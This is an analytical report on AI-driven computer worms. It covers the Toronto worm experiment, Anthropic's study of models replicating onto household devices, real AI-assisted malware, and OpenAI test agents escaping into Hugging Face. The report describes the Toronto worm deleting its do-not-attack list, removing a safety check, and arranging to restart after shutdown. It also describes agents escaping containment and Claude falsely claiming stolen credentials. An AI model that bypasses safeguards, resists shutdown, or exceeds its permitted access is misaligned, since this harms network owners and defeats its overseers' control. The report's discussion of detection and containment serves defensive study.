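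Faster patching would have helped only part of the test network. The 18 hosts without a catalogued flaw account for 178 of the 337 takeovers, or about 12 per run. If the owners had fixed every catalogued flaw before the worm arrived, it might still have taken over about a third of the network. The number would probably be lower, because the worm would have had fewer hosts to attack from and fewer places to find passwords. The takeovers of hosts without catalogued flaws are the best support in the data for Papernot's point that no single software fix would stop such a worm.

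### Why growth was not exponential

The number of hosts infected by the Toronto worm rose roughly linearly and then more slowly, whereas the growth equation predicts exponential growth at first. The worm took about five days to reach half of the network. If reaching a host means running a copy on it, the worm added about 3.3 hosts a day over the first five days and two a day over the last two days.

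Slow reasoning explains the long timescale, since each host required hundreds of queries to the model. But it does not by itself explain the straight line, because ten slow copies should still do more work than one.

The shared pool probably explains part of it. Each run could have only about ten questions answered at a time, so once there were more than about ten copies, each new one slowed down the others. In the growth equation, *K* fell as the worm spread, much as it did when Slammer's copies competed for bandwidth. The pool cannot explain the first two or three days, when there were fewer than about ten copies. The early copies may have had too little to do, since the worm could not get into some hosts until it found the right password.

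The network was also too small to show much exponential growth. A worm that starts on one host runs out of targets after about five doublings on a network of 33 hosts. The results are therefore almost no use for predicting how fast such a worm would spread through a large network. At a constant 3.3 new hosts a day, the worm would take 83 years to reach 100,000 hosts. If it had instead reached half of the test network by doubling steadily, its doubling time would have been about 30 hours, and at that pace it would reach 100,000 hosts in three weeks. Because the pool never grew, the experiment could not show whether captured GPUs would speed up the spread.

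### Containing the worm

The researchers assumed that the worm would gain full control of any machine it ran on and could switch off any safeguard there. They therefore placed the controls they relied on in the physical servers that hosted the virtual machines, where the worm had no access. Those controls blocked all traffic to the Internet and met requests for common software with copies stored in the laboratory. The worm never escaped, but a review after the experiments found one small gap through which a copy of the worm could have sent one-way messages to the laboratory's own servers, though not beyond them.

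The assumption proved correct. As an extra precaution, the researchers had put a list of addresses the worm must not attack in its code, and the worm sometimes found the list and deleted the address it was about to target. A second safeguard checked that each copy was running inside a virtual machine, but an error in this check stopped copies from starting on some hosts. Several times, the copy that had launched them removed the check and tried again. In two runs, a copy also set the host to restart it if anyone shut it down. The researchers had told the worm to spread, but had not asked it to bypass their precautions or survive a shutdown.

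In one run, the researchers mistakenly packaged the worm with a file of administrator passwords for the test network. The worm found the file, its copies shared the passwords, and it spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand, but they missed one that still had the passwords, and it reinfected the network. They left this run out of their results. The worm's code was the same as in the other runs, so the difference came from the passwords. A company that cleaned its machines after such an outbreak but didn't change its passwords could be reinfected in the same way.

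### What the researchers withheld

The published paper does not name the model or describe important parts of the software around it. The team has not released its code, and is setting up a process for the university to vet researchers who want access for defensive work. Before publishing, the team showed the findings to national science, security and defence bodies and asked Canadian authorities how to disclose them without helping attackers. It also gave the prototype no means of hiding.

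Guan and colleagues argue that keeping quiet would have been unethical, because criminals and governments are probably working on the same thing and defenders need time to prepare. Mike Wilkes, chief information security officer at Aikido Security, made the same assumption about attackers when he spoke to TechTarget. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University, otherwise a sceptic, told Live Science that academics should study such threats in controlled conditions before malicious actors build them.

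Because the team withheld the details, other scientists cannot repeat the experiment without its permission, and nobody outside the team can check how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the software around it. The researchers attribute most of the result to the software, and say that earlier tests underrated small models by testing them with simpler software. If they are right, the withheld description of the software is the most important part of the work, which is also a good reason not to publish it. The University of Toronto says that building such a worm still takes technical expertise.

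In an October interview, eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), Papernot complained that researchers learn about security incidents only when AI developers choose to release information, and he called for mandatory reporting. He also wanted developers to test new models offline at first, and an international body to set standards for training and containing them. He stressed that a human has to launch the worm.

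### How much the results mean outside the laboratory

Guan and colleagues say that the limits of their experiment do not affect its main finding. They say that a worm that reasons, copies itself and captures computing power is possible whether or not this prototype could beat real defences, and that better models will make fewer coding mistakes. It is reasonable to claim that such a worm is possible, because each part worked in the laboratory and nothing obvious prevents someone from combining them. Whether it would keep spreading on a real network depends on how many reachable hosts are vulnerable and how quickly defenders react, and the experiment fixed both in the worm's favour.

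Most of the outside criticism concerned this gap. Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University told Live Science that the study was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". Trevor Horwitz, chief information security officer at TrustNet, told TechTarget that the inconsistent set-ups and old systems on real company networks make it harder for a worm to spread. Wilkes pointed out in the same article that these conditions could also help a worm, since the Toronto prototype exploited forgotten machines and inconsistent settings.

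Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, said in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behaviour can set off alarms. The figures for each host support him. The worm made 659 failed attempts in 15 runs, about 44 per run. If a monitoring system had a 5% chance of catching each one, it would raise at least one alarm in 90% of runs. With a 1% chance, it would do so in 36%. An alarm helps only if someone acts on it, but at the pace of the test runs, defenders would have had days to respond.

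Other specialists were more alarmed. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos". Anthropic's Mythos model found previously unknown flaws, while the Toronto worm used published flaws and familiar kinds of mistake. McGraw's argument is about access, because Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos but nobody can recall an open-weight model. David Lie called the work a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, and added that the same technology can help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Lie is less of an outsider than most of the others, since he works at the same university and commented on the team's manuscript.

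Some of the team's public statements go further than its data. The University of Toronto said that the worm could seize control of an entire network, but on average it took over 70% of an undefended one. Papernot told the New York Times that "you have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this", but stopping an outbreak requires only an *R*₀ below 1. The team concedes in its FAQ that even basic barriers between parts of the network would have limited the worm substantially.

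Jamieson O'Reilly, who had also criticised Palisade's study for using soft targets, told Goldman that security teams could notice the transfer of large model files. Palisade's study had faced the same objection. The main Toronto runs did not test this, because the shared pool removed the need to move model files. In the published design, only hosts with a GPU need the files, so most infections would not involve such a transfer. O'Reilly expects the defenders' advantage to shrink as models become smaller.

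## Running AI on cheap household devices, October 2026

In the Toronto team's design, infected hosts with a GPU do the reasoning for the weaker ones. Defenders can therefore concentrate on machines with GPUs, because a GPU that can run a capable model is expensive and usually belongs to an organisation with some reason to watch it. Defenders would lose this advantage if many weak devices could share the reasoning. Household devices are plentiful and often badly protected, and Mirai infected about 600,000 of them in 2016.

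In a study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded on 12 October that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes (small computers that play Internet video on a television). Small models here have up to about 30 billion weights. Some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

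The conclusion draws on three experiments, which used different models and different hardware.

| What the experiment tested | Model | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether cheap devices can run a model together | Gemma 4, 26 billion weights | 15 Android TV boxes | It ran, at 0.39 tokens a second |
| Whether a small model can get inference running on varied hardware | A model with 9 billion weights | 9 types of hardware | It succeeded on 8 types |
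| Whether a model can spread through a network | GLM-5.2 | 8 cloud computers imitating Android devices | It reached all 8 in four of five trials |

### Fifteen TV boxes

Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory. Even at one byte per weight, Gemma's 26 billion weights would fill 26 gigabytes, so no single box could hold the model. Each of the 15 boxes held a piece of it, and they produced answers together.

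The boxes wrote very slowly, at 0.39 tokens a second. Saxton (2026) gives this figure, taken from the study, in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word, so the boxes wrote about 18 words a minute, which is slower than most people type.

This experiment shows only that a capable model does not need a GPU. The researchers did not try to make the boxes attack anything or copy the model elsewhere, and they had bought and connected all 15 themselves.

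### Unfamiliar hardware

The Morris worm could infect only the two kinds of computer its author had prepared it for. Household devices vary much more than the Windows machines that Code Red and Slammer attacked, and a worm that carries a model has to get that model working on whatever hardware it finds. In the second experiment, Zhou and Freeman's 9-billion-weight model got itself working on eight of nine types of hardware. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) names only one model of that size, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B.

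Eight out of nine is a count of hardware types, not a success rate. Nolan reports that the first generation of small models succeeded at a set-up task 45% of the time. The rate rose to as high as 84% when the models left notes for later copies of themselves. Even at 45%, a model would have a 95% chance of passing a given hardware type within five attempts, if a type counted as soon as any attempt on it worked.

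Code Red's copies did not learn from one another, so later copies were no better at spreading than the first. If set-up was the step limiting the worm's growth, a rise in the set-up success rate from 45% to 84% would nearly double *K* in the growth equation during the outbreak. But 84% is the best result among the later generations, and the best of several results usually overstates typical performance. It also covers only set-up, after the model has gained access to the device.

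### The copying test

The third experiment came closest to a worm. The researchers planted a copy on one of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices, and told it to find the other seven, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step in four of five trials. No other open-weight model did so. Zhou and Freeman say that models stronger than GLM-5.2 can also complete every step, so those must be closed models. Red Code lists Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 among the models used.

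The devices were easy to enter. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the researchers had removed some security steps, including the password check before the devices accepted commands. According to Saxton, the study calls its results an upper bound for this reason. Palisade's agents at least had to find and exploit a planted flaw.

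Five trials are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since a true rate anywhere from 30% to 99% could plausibly produce four successes. One of the eight machines had the worm from the start, so a complete success meant seven new infections, or three doublings, which is too few to say much about how such a worm would grow.

### The missing combination

Arntz (2026) writes in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* that no model in the experiments was both capable enough to replicate and small enough for the consumer hardware. GLM-5.2 could complete the chain but is too large for the devices the study is about, while Gemma fitted on 15 TV boxes but could not complete it. In the study's words, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

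Small models failed to complete the steps in sequence. Arntz lists four stages: finding a device, gaining the ability to run code on it, setting up the software for a model, and continuing from the new host. A model that succeeds at each stage 80% of the time looks competent when the stages are tested separately, but it completes all four only 41% of the time. At 95% per stage, it completes all four 81% of the time. A modest improvement at each stage can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

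In Palisade's tests, however, Qwen3.6-27B, which is also below 30 billion weights, broke into hosts and copied itself onto them. So models of this size can sometimes carry out the steps in sequence when the target has a data-centre GPU. Red Code does not list this model among those Anthropic used, though its list may be incomplete.

Models that fit on a single weak device are even less capable. Saxton ran the 1-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 on the 4-gigabyte computer that helps run his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then reported switching on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. This was one person's evening project with a very small model, so it is weak evidence about models nine or 26 times the size.

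### How slow it would be

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm of this kind to have a doubling time of days. Slammer's was a few seconds.

Even that may be optimistic for hardware like the TV boxes. The Toronto worm queried its model hundreds of times per host. If a worm needs 300 answers of 200 tokens each to take over one device, a group of 15 boxes that together generate 0.39 tokens a second would need 43 hours to write them. The group would need nearly four weeks to take over 15 more boxes, enough for a second group that could reason independently. This estimate excludes failed attempts and the time the model spends reading. A doubling time of days would therefore require either much less reasoning per device or faster hardware.

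GPUs are still far faster. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) gives a speed of about 200 tokens a second for another model, with 26 billion weights, on two older gaming GPUs. That is more than 500 times as fast as the 15 boxes, so matching one such computer would take about 7,700 boxes. The cameras and routers of 2016 were less powerful than these boxes, but even if all 600,000 devices that Mirai held at its peak had matched them, together they would have generated text only about as fast as 78 gaming computers. The two speeds come from different models and set-ups, but no reasonable correction would close the gap.

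Weak devices can do only a little reasoning. They would be useful to an attacker because they are scattered among hundreds of thousands of owners. Zhou and Freeman stress that such a worm would have no central point to shut off, which was also true of Code Red. But a worm that downloaded its weights from a public site, which the study mentions as one possibility, would depend on whoever ran that site.

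With a doubling time of three days, a worm that started on one device would need about eight weeks to reach 600,000. Defenders would have time to study it, which they did not have with Slammer, but stopping it would be harder. At that pace, *R*₀ falls below 1 only if devices stay infected for less than 4.3 days on average, and few people inspect a TV box that often. If the average owner took two months to clean or replace an infected device, *R*₀ would be about 14.

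This is probably the best argument for Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay" (statement reproduced in ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). The argument depends on the worm being able to get into enough devices, which the study did not test.

### Objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system project and runs the software company CIQ, wrote in a post on X that Nolan quotes that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and even then had not demonstrated what its headline suggested. He gave three reasons: the researchers used their own testing software to launch the AI programs, told the programs to spread, and left the target machines open.

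His third reason is the strongest, and Zhou and Freeman concede it. Its importance depends on how many real devices are as open as those in the test. Some certainly were in the years before Mirai, but that does not show what share of today's TV boxes are. The instruction to spread is not a flaw in the test, because a worm's author would give the same instruction. It is also fair for the testing software to start the first copy, since somebody has to do that for any worm. If the software also started later copies, the experiment skipped part of what a worm must do for itself.

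Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told the news agency AFP that the findings fitted related research, but that nobody had independently verified them. He considered people who use AI to improve their attacks a bigger threat at present than AI systems going rogue. Arntz, who reports his comments, adds that limited computing power could slow the spread and that large file transfers and constant communication between devices could reveal the worm.

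The specialists who spoke to Live Science about Palisade's study also raised the traffic problem, but they were thinking of hundreds of gigabytes moving across a monitored company network. A small model is a fraction of that size, and most homes have nobody monitoring the network. But an Internet provider could notice a TV box uploading gigabytes to strangers, because TV boxes normally download video. Splitting a model between devices adds to the traffic, because the devices must exchange data for every token. Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so much of that data would cross the Internet.

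### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small open-weight models will match GLM-5.2's ability at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They wrote that worms carrying such a model might become possible "soon after". ABC News reported the 2026 forecast as a warning that small models might replicate autonomously by the end of the year. That is a stronger claim, because a model could match GLM-5.2 in the simplified test and still fail against a device with a password.

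The forecast extends the trend by only eleven weeks, so a change in the underlying rate of progress is less of a worry, but the date is sensitive to chance. Small models improve in jumps, when a developer releases a new one. If a release slipped from December to February, the forecast would be wrong even if the trend held.

It also assumes that general progress carries over to this task. Small models could already do most of the separate steps, but they need to be more reliable to finish a long job, and short tests may not measure that reliability well.

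Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model with 26 billion weights that Thinking Machines has released since then, beats the similarly sized Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding tests, according to Botmonster Tech's review of 26 November. But it ranked below Qwen in the first independent test of real coding work, because it read the code and edited no files. None of these tests involved copying a model to another machine, so they cannot settle the forecast. They do suggest that a small model can beat its rivals on benchmarks and still leave a job unfinished, which is how small models failed in Anthropic's test.

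Qwen3.8-27B may be the better candidate, even though it did worse on the benchmarks. It is a later version of the model that copied itself in Palisade's study, and Botmonster Tech still recommends it for heavy editing. To fulfil the forecast, it or another model of its size would have to spread through the eight open devices about as reliably as GLM-5.2 did. It would also have to run on something like the 15 TV boxes, at about their speed.

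## AI in real self-spreading attacks, 2025 and 2026

Outside laboratories, attackers have so far used AI models only in attacks that did not spread by themselves. The worms they released used no model, although one from February 2026 contained disabled code for using a model on its victims' machines.

The table shows which of the main real cases had each of the three features that the Toronto team designed its worm to combine. It also includes a research prototype that people mistook for a criminal's work and an accidental attack by OpenAI's test agents.

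| Case | What it was | Did it spread by itself? | Did a model make decisions during the attack? | Did the model run on victims' machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Malware hidden in a programming tool | No | To a small extent, in searching for secrets | No |
| PromptLock, August 2025 | University prototype of ransomware | No | Yes, in tests | It had no victims |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Worm in shared software packages | Yes | No | No |
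| PROMPTSTEAL, 2025 | Russian spying program used against Ukraine | No | It wrote commands for fixed tasks | No |
| PROMPTFLUX, 2025 | Unfinished malware | It tried to | It only rewrote the malware's code | No |
| Espionage with Claude, disclosed November 2025 | Break-ins by a Chinese state group | No | Yes | No |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Worm in shared software packages | Yes | No, the code for this was disabled | No, for the same reason |
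| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Break-in by OpenAI's test agents | No sign of it | Yes | No |

None of these cases combines all three features. The list is not complete, and it is weakest on package worms after February 2026.

### The Nx compromise

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public collections. The largest collection for JavaScript is npm. Anyone who can publish a new version of a popular package can get code onto the machines of everyone who installs that version.

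On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool programmers use to build software. They had stolen one of the project's publishing credentials, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025). The malware searched each machine for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and posted what it found on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency, lists the compromise's severity as 9.6 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-10894*.

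The malware also tried to use AI tools that victims had already installed. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) names Gemini, Claude and Amazon Q. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) calls the attack the first documented case of malware using such tools to search a machine and steal data.

The tools were on the victims' machines, but the models behind them ran on the servers of Google, Anthropic and Amazon. The requests came from the victims' own accounts, which helped the attackers. The companies had no attacker's account to close and could stop the requests only by recognising them from their content. The models played a small part in the attack, because the attackers had set the task in advance and ordinary code in the same malware was already collecting credentials.

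The malicious versions were online for just over five hours. Nx had about four million downloads a week, or roughly 120,000 in five hours. Many of those would have been of older versions, and Kurmi estimates that thousands of developers may have been exposed.

Removing the packages stopped new infections but not the damage. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* describes a second wave on 28 August, in which the attackers logged in to victims' GitHub accounts with credentials the malware had stolen. Over about 48 hours, they made thousands of private repositories public. The attackers carried out this wave themselves, so the Nx malware was not a worm.

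### Shai-Hulud and its successors

Shai-Hulud, which appeared less than three weeks later, was a worm. It stole programmers' credentials and used them to infect other packages that the same people published. Anyone who installed an infected package could then have their own credentials stolen. The worm is named after the title under which it published stolen credentials on GitHub, a reference to the giant sandworms in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, including several from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, put the number at more than 500.

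These two counts are a poor guide to the worm's speed, although they would give a doubling time of about five days. CISA took its figure from an article dated 15 September, a day before the lower count, so at least part of the increase probably came from researchers finding packages that were already infected. Both figures are also counts of packages, and one package can reach a single machine or many thousands.

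Shai-Hulud exploited trust, as NotPetya had, and did not need a software flaw on the machines it reached. Programmers trusted the infected packages, and npm accepted the stolen credentials. Because the worm depended on npm's central collection of packages, npm could remove infected ones for everyone at once, which nobody could do for Slammer.

The worm did not use an AI model while it spread. Neither did a second version, which infected hundreds of packages in November 2025. Their success shows that a worm can still spread widely with a method fixed in advance, if that method works against many targets.

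SANDWORM_MODE, found in February 2026, comes closest to combining the three features. It spread through npm packages and contained code meant to call Ollama, a program for running open-weight models locally. Sonatype's *SANDWORM_MODE* describes this as an attempt to use the infected machine's own AI to rewrite parts of the malware. The Ollama code did not run in any of the samples researchers examined.

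Even with that code switched on, SANDWORM_MODE would have made much less use of AI than the Toronto worm. It would have used a model to change how the malware looked, not to choose targets or work out how to enter them. It also needed Ollama to be installed already, whereas the Toronto worm was designed to bring its own model.

Researchers at the security company Socket thought the attackers were still testing it. According to SC Media, a related program that the same attackers published on 17 February contained destructive code they had disabled and comments that made its purpose obvious. Socket suggested that the program "may not have been intended for public release yet". If it was an early draft, the disabled code is better evidence of the attackers' intentions than of their abilities.

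### Malware that queries a model

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) lists five pieces of malware with new uses of AI. Of these, PROMPTSTEAL, QUIETVAULT and FRUITSHELL had appeared in real operations. QUIETVAULT steals credentials and uses AI tools installed on the victim's machine. It is probably the same program as the Nx malware, which closely fits Google's description. FRUITSHELL carried text meant to mislead the AI systems that defenders use to analyse malware, but did not use a model itself.

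PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. The Russian state group APT28 used it against Ukraine, disguising it as an image generator. It used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands for gathering information about the computer and copying documents, ran the commands without checking them, and sent the results to the attackers.

The model wrote the commands, but the attackers had already decided what those commands should do. A prewritten list of commands could have collected much the same documents. The model also ran on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that stores and runs AI models for others, so the attack depended on access that the company could cut off. Google thinks the attackers got that access with stolen credentials.

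In Google's account, PROMPTSTEAL sent the prompts itself and searched folders on one computer. Google does not describe it spreading to other computers. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) instead gives the impression that hackers could talk to the malware through prompts and that it moved around a system as it stole data.

PROMPTFLUX tried to spread by copying itself to removable drives and shared network folders. It was also designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus programs would not recognise it, and one version was meant to do this every hour. Viruses were changing their own appearance long before language models existed, so only the use of a model was new. Google found unfinished features and judged that the malware could not yet break into a device or network. Because the malware depended on Gemini, Google could disable the accounts and other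 resources behind it.

The fifth program, PromptLock, shows how easily people can misread such evidence. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, a program that used a model to write its scripts as it ran. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own prototype, which they had uploaded to a public malware-scanning site during testing without marking it as academic work. Google lists it as a proof of concept that can search, steal and encrypt files, but does not list spreading among its abilities.

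Most attackers were using AI in more ordinary ways. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that in the last quarter of 2025, AI made them more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. A worm written with a model's help before release is still a fixed-exploit worm, however good its code.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

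In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions in each operation.

This is the clearest case of a model making decisions in a deliberate attack on real victims. But people chose the target organisations, and Claude stayed on Anthropic's servers. Breaking into an organisation did not give the attackers another copy of Claude, so the number of attackers in the growth equation did not rise with the number of victims. Anthropic was able to end the campaign by closing accounts.

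Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. The Toronto worm had a simpler test of success, which was whether a new copy started.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the largest known attack by AI agents, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The attack was not a worm, although it could have looked like one from outside.

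METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had started all the agents itself, among tens of thousands in the same tests. The number of agents using the board rose as more discovered it and OpenAI launched new batches. METR's account of those days describes no agent copying itself to another machine.

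The agents placed a small control program on Hugging Face's servers to collect instructions and return results. The models that produced the instructions kept running at OpenAI. A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, probably because something at OpenAI ended their runs. All the main coordinators of the attack stopped too, and activity fell sharply. If copies of the models had been running on the captured servers, they would have continued.

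The agent that started the message board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time left, and the newer agent went on to direct hundreds of others. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours of one agent's breakthrough. The rise resembles an outbreak, but of information passed between agents that were already running. The most similar AI worms are prompts that spread between AI assistants.

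METR's evidence on copying is good but indirect. METR searched about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning for 12 kinds of behaviour, which did not include self-copying. AI agents did most of the reading, and METR describes them as often unreliable. The investigation also stopped at 13 July, before agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

### How much missing reports prove

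A large AI-driven worm would be hard to miss because it would infect machines belonging to many unconnected owners, any of whom could raise the alarm. Security companies also have a strong interest in announcing firsts, as Kurmi, Google and ESET all did in 2025, and a worm with all three features would be a more important first than any of theirs. Zhou and Freeman still described such worms as a future possibility in October 2026.

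It is harder to recognise that a model is choosing the attacks than to notice an attack. A worm that enters each machine in a different way could look like several unrelated break-ins until someone examined a copy. Even OpenAI, which had records of its agents' actions, did not connect the agents with the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, nine days after they first ran code there. It had received alerts about related activity on 27 June and 5 July.

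Reports are also biased towards attackers who use a company's model. Google could study PROMPTFLUX partly because it called Gemini. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign. Anthropic found the Chinese group among its users. The companies would not get this kind of information from a worm that ran its own model.

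Suppose someone initially sees a 20% chance that an attacker has already released a worm with all three features. If 80% of such worms would have been recognised and reported by now, the lack of a report lowers that chance to about 5%. If only 30% would have been reported, it lowers the chance to about 15%. These percentages are invented, but the higher detection rate is reasonable for a worm that reached thousands of organisations, and the lower one for a worm that infected a few machines and then died out.

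## The two kinds of worm compared, and what this means for defence

The figures for fixed-exploit worms come from real outbreaks, but those for AI-driven worms come from laboratory networks because nobody has reported such a worm anywhere else.

| | Fixed-exploit worms | AI-driven worms |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Infections doubled every 8.5 seconds (Slammer) or 37 minutes (Code Red) | Five days to reach half of 33 hosts (Toronto); 30 to 60 minutes per copy on easy, prepared targets (Palisade) |
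| Reach | One flaw (Slammer) to five routes (Nimda) | Many flaws, weak passwords and careless settings |
| Size | 404 bytes (Slammer) to about 60,000 bytes (Nimda) | About 54 gigabytes for a model with 27 billion weights, on hosts that run it |
| What a copy needs to spread | An infected host and a network connection | Answers from a host that can run a model |
| Recognition | Copies are nearly identical | Attacks differ from host to host |

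### Speed

Slammer infected most of its victims before anyone could respond. If the number of machines infected by the Toronto worm had doubled at a steady rate, the doubling time would have been about 30 hours, roughly 50 times Code Red's and nearly 13,000 times Slammer's. Guan and colleagues expect such worms to speed up as models and hardware become more efficient. The worms are still unlikely to match Slammer, which was so fast because it did not have to analyse its targets.

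The model in Palisade's tests copied itself much faster. In the run from Canada to India, it made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or one every 54 minutes. If every infected host kept up that pace, each would infect 1.1 victims an hour, compared with about 1.8 for Code Red. The 1.1 figure is an upper limit, because the researchers had prepared an easy target for each copy. At the model's usual success rate of 33%, each host would infect about 0.4 victims an hour, assuming that failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

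Defenders would therefore probably have hours or days to respond, compared with a minute at most for Slammer. In that time people could investigate an alarm, disconnect machines and change passwords, but only if they noticed the worm. A worm that doubles every 30 hours could grow from one host to about 250 in ten days, the median detection time that Air and colleagues cite.

### Reach

Installing one patch made a machine immune to Slammer. The Toronto worm had no fixed list of attacks. Guan and colleagues report that its success rate averaged 52% against publicly catalogued flaws and 55% against weaknesses that no vendor could patch. These averages count each host equally, however often the worm attacked it.

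A single patch blocks only one of the ways a worm that reasons can get into a host. To protect the host, its owner has to fix every weakness that the worm's model can find and use, including poor passwords and unsafe settings.

Running a variety of software also protects less against an AI-driven worm. If half of a company's machines run Windows and half run Linux, a worm with one Windows exploit can infect at most half of them, but an AI-driven worm can attack both halves. Variety helps only if the model is worse at attacking some systems than others. The Toronto worm was less successful on Windows, where it gained an administrator's powers in fewer than half of its attempts, compared with 72% for similar attacks on Linux.

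Repeated attempts reduce even that benefit. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success on one system and a 70% chance on another, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 78% on the first and 97% on the second. Guan and colleagues recommend installing fewer programs on each host, since every program may add a weakness. Their advice is closer to the Air Force workshop's case for one carefully prepared set-up than to Geer's case for variety.

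The Toronto experiment cannot show how much of a real network such a worm would reach, because every host on the test network was vulnerable. The worm took control of 70% of them. If only one host in 20 had a weakness it could use, then at the same success rate it would take control of 3.5% of the network.

A worm that reasons also loses more time on well-protected hosts than Slammer did. Slammer lost a fraction of a millisecond on each wasted packet, whereas an AI-driven worm may make hundreds of model queries on a host before giving up. If it spent as long on protected hosts as on vulnerable ones, and one host in 20 was vulnerable, its doubling time would rise from 30 hours to 25 days. The slowdown would be smaller if the worm gave up on protected hosts sooner. Even so, each host that defenders secure removes a target and slows the worm's search for others.

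### Size

A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, about 130 million times the size of Slammer's 404-byte packet. At one byte per weight, it would take up half as much space. Palisade's larger model had 122 billion weights and took up roughly 119 gigabytes, or about one byte per weight.

Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, a host can send Slammer's packet in about 0.03 milliseconds but needs 72 minutes to send the 54-gigabyte model.

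Slammer nevertheless produced far more traffic in total, because it sent its packets to random addresses and wasted nearly all of them. A host sending 4,000 packets a second would send 54 gigabytes in a little over nine hours. At the peak, the infected hosts together sent that much about every two and a half seconds. This traffic crashed networks, and *Slammer Worm Dissection* recommends preventing a few machines from using all of a critical network's capacity. A model transfer sends one large file to one chosen host. Most company networks could carry it without failing, so defenders cannot rely on an outage to alert them.

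Only the hosts that run the model need its weights. In the Toronto team's design, the other 28 of the 33 hosts would have received the worm's program without the weights.

In most of Palisade's successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the attacking host, but in some it downloaded them from Hugging Face's public collection. Defenders therefore need to watch for large downloads from outside as well as transfers between their own machines. On a server with no reason to hold a language model, tens of gigabytes of new weights are strong evidence of an intruder. A machine without weights may still be infected, since most infected hosts would not have them.

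### Dependence on hosts that can run a model

Any host infected with Slammer could spread it without help, but a copy of an AI-driven worm can work out new attacks only while it can query a model on its own host or on another host it can reach.

Guan and colleagues say that their worm has no single point of failure and that disabling any subset of infected hosts would not stop it. The first claim is reasonable once the worm has captured several model hosts, because a copy that loses contact with one is designed to switch to another. The second claim cannot be true of every subset, because disabling all the model hosts would leave the remaining copies unable to reason.

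The Toronto results suggest that after a week, about three of roughly 20 infected hosts would have been running the model. If defenders cleaned ten of the 20 at random, they would have about a 10% chance of removing all three. If they knew which hosts ran the model, they could stop the reasoning by disconnecting those three.

The main runs did not test switching between captured model hosts. Each copy sent its model queries to the copy that had created it, which passed them up the chain to the machine where the run had begun. A fifth-generation copy therefore depended on five other machines. If each independently had a 10% chance of being disconnected, the copy would have a 41% chance of losing access to the model.

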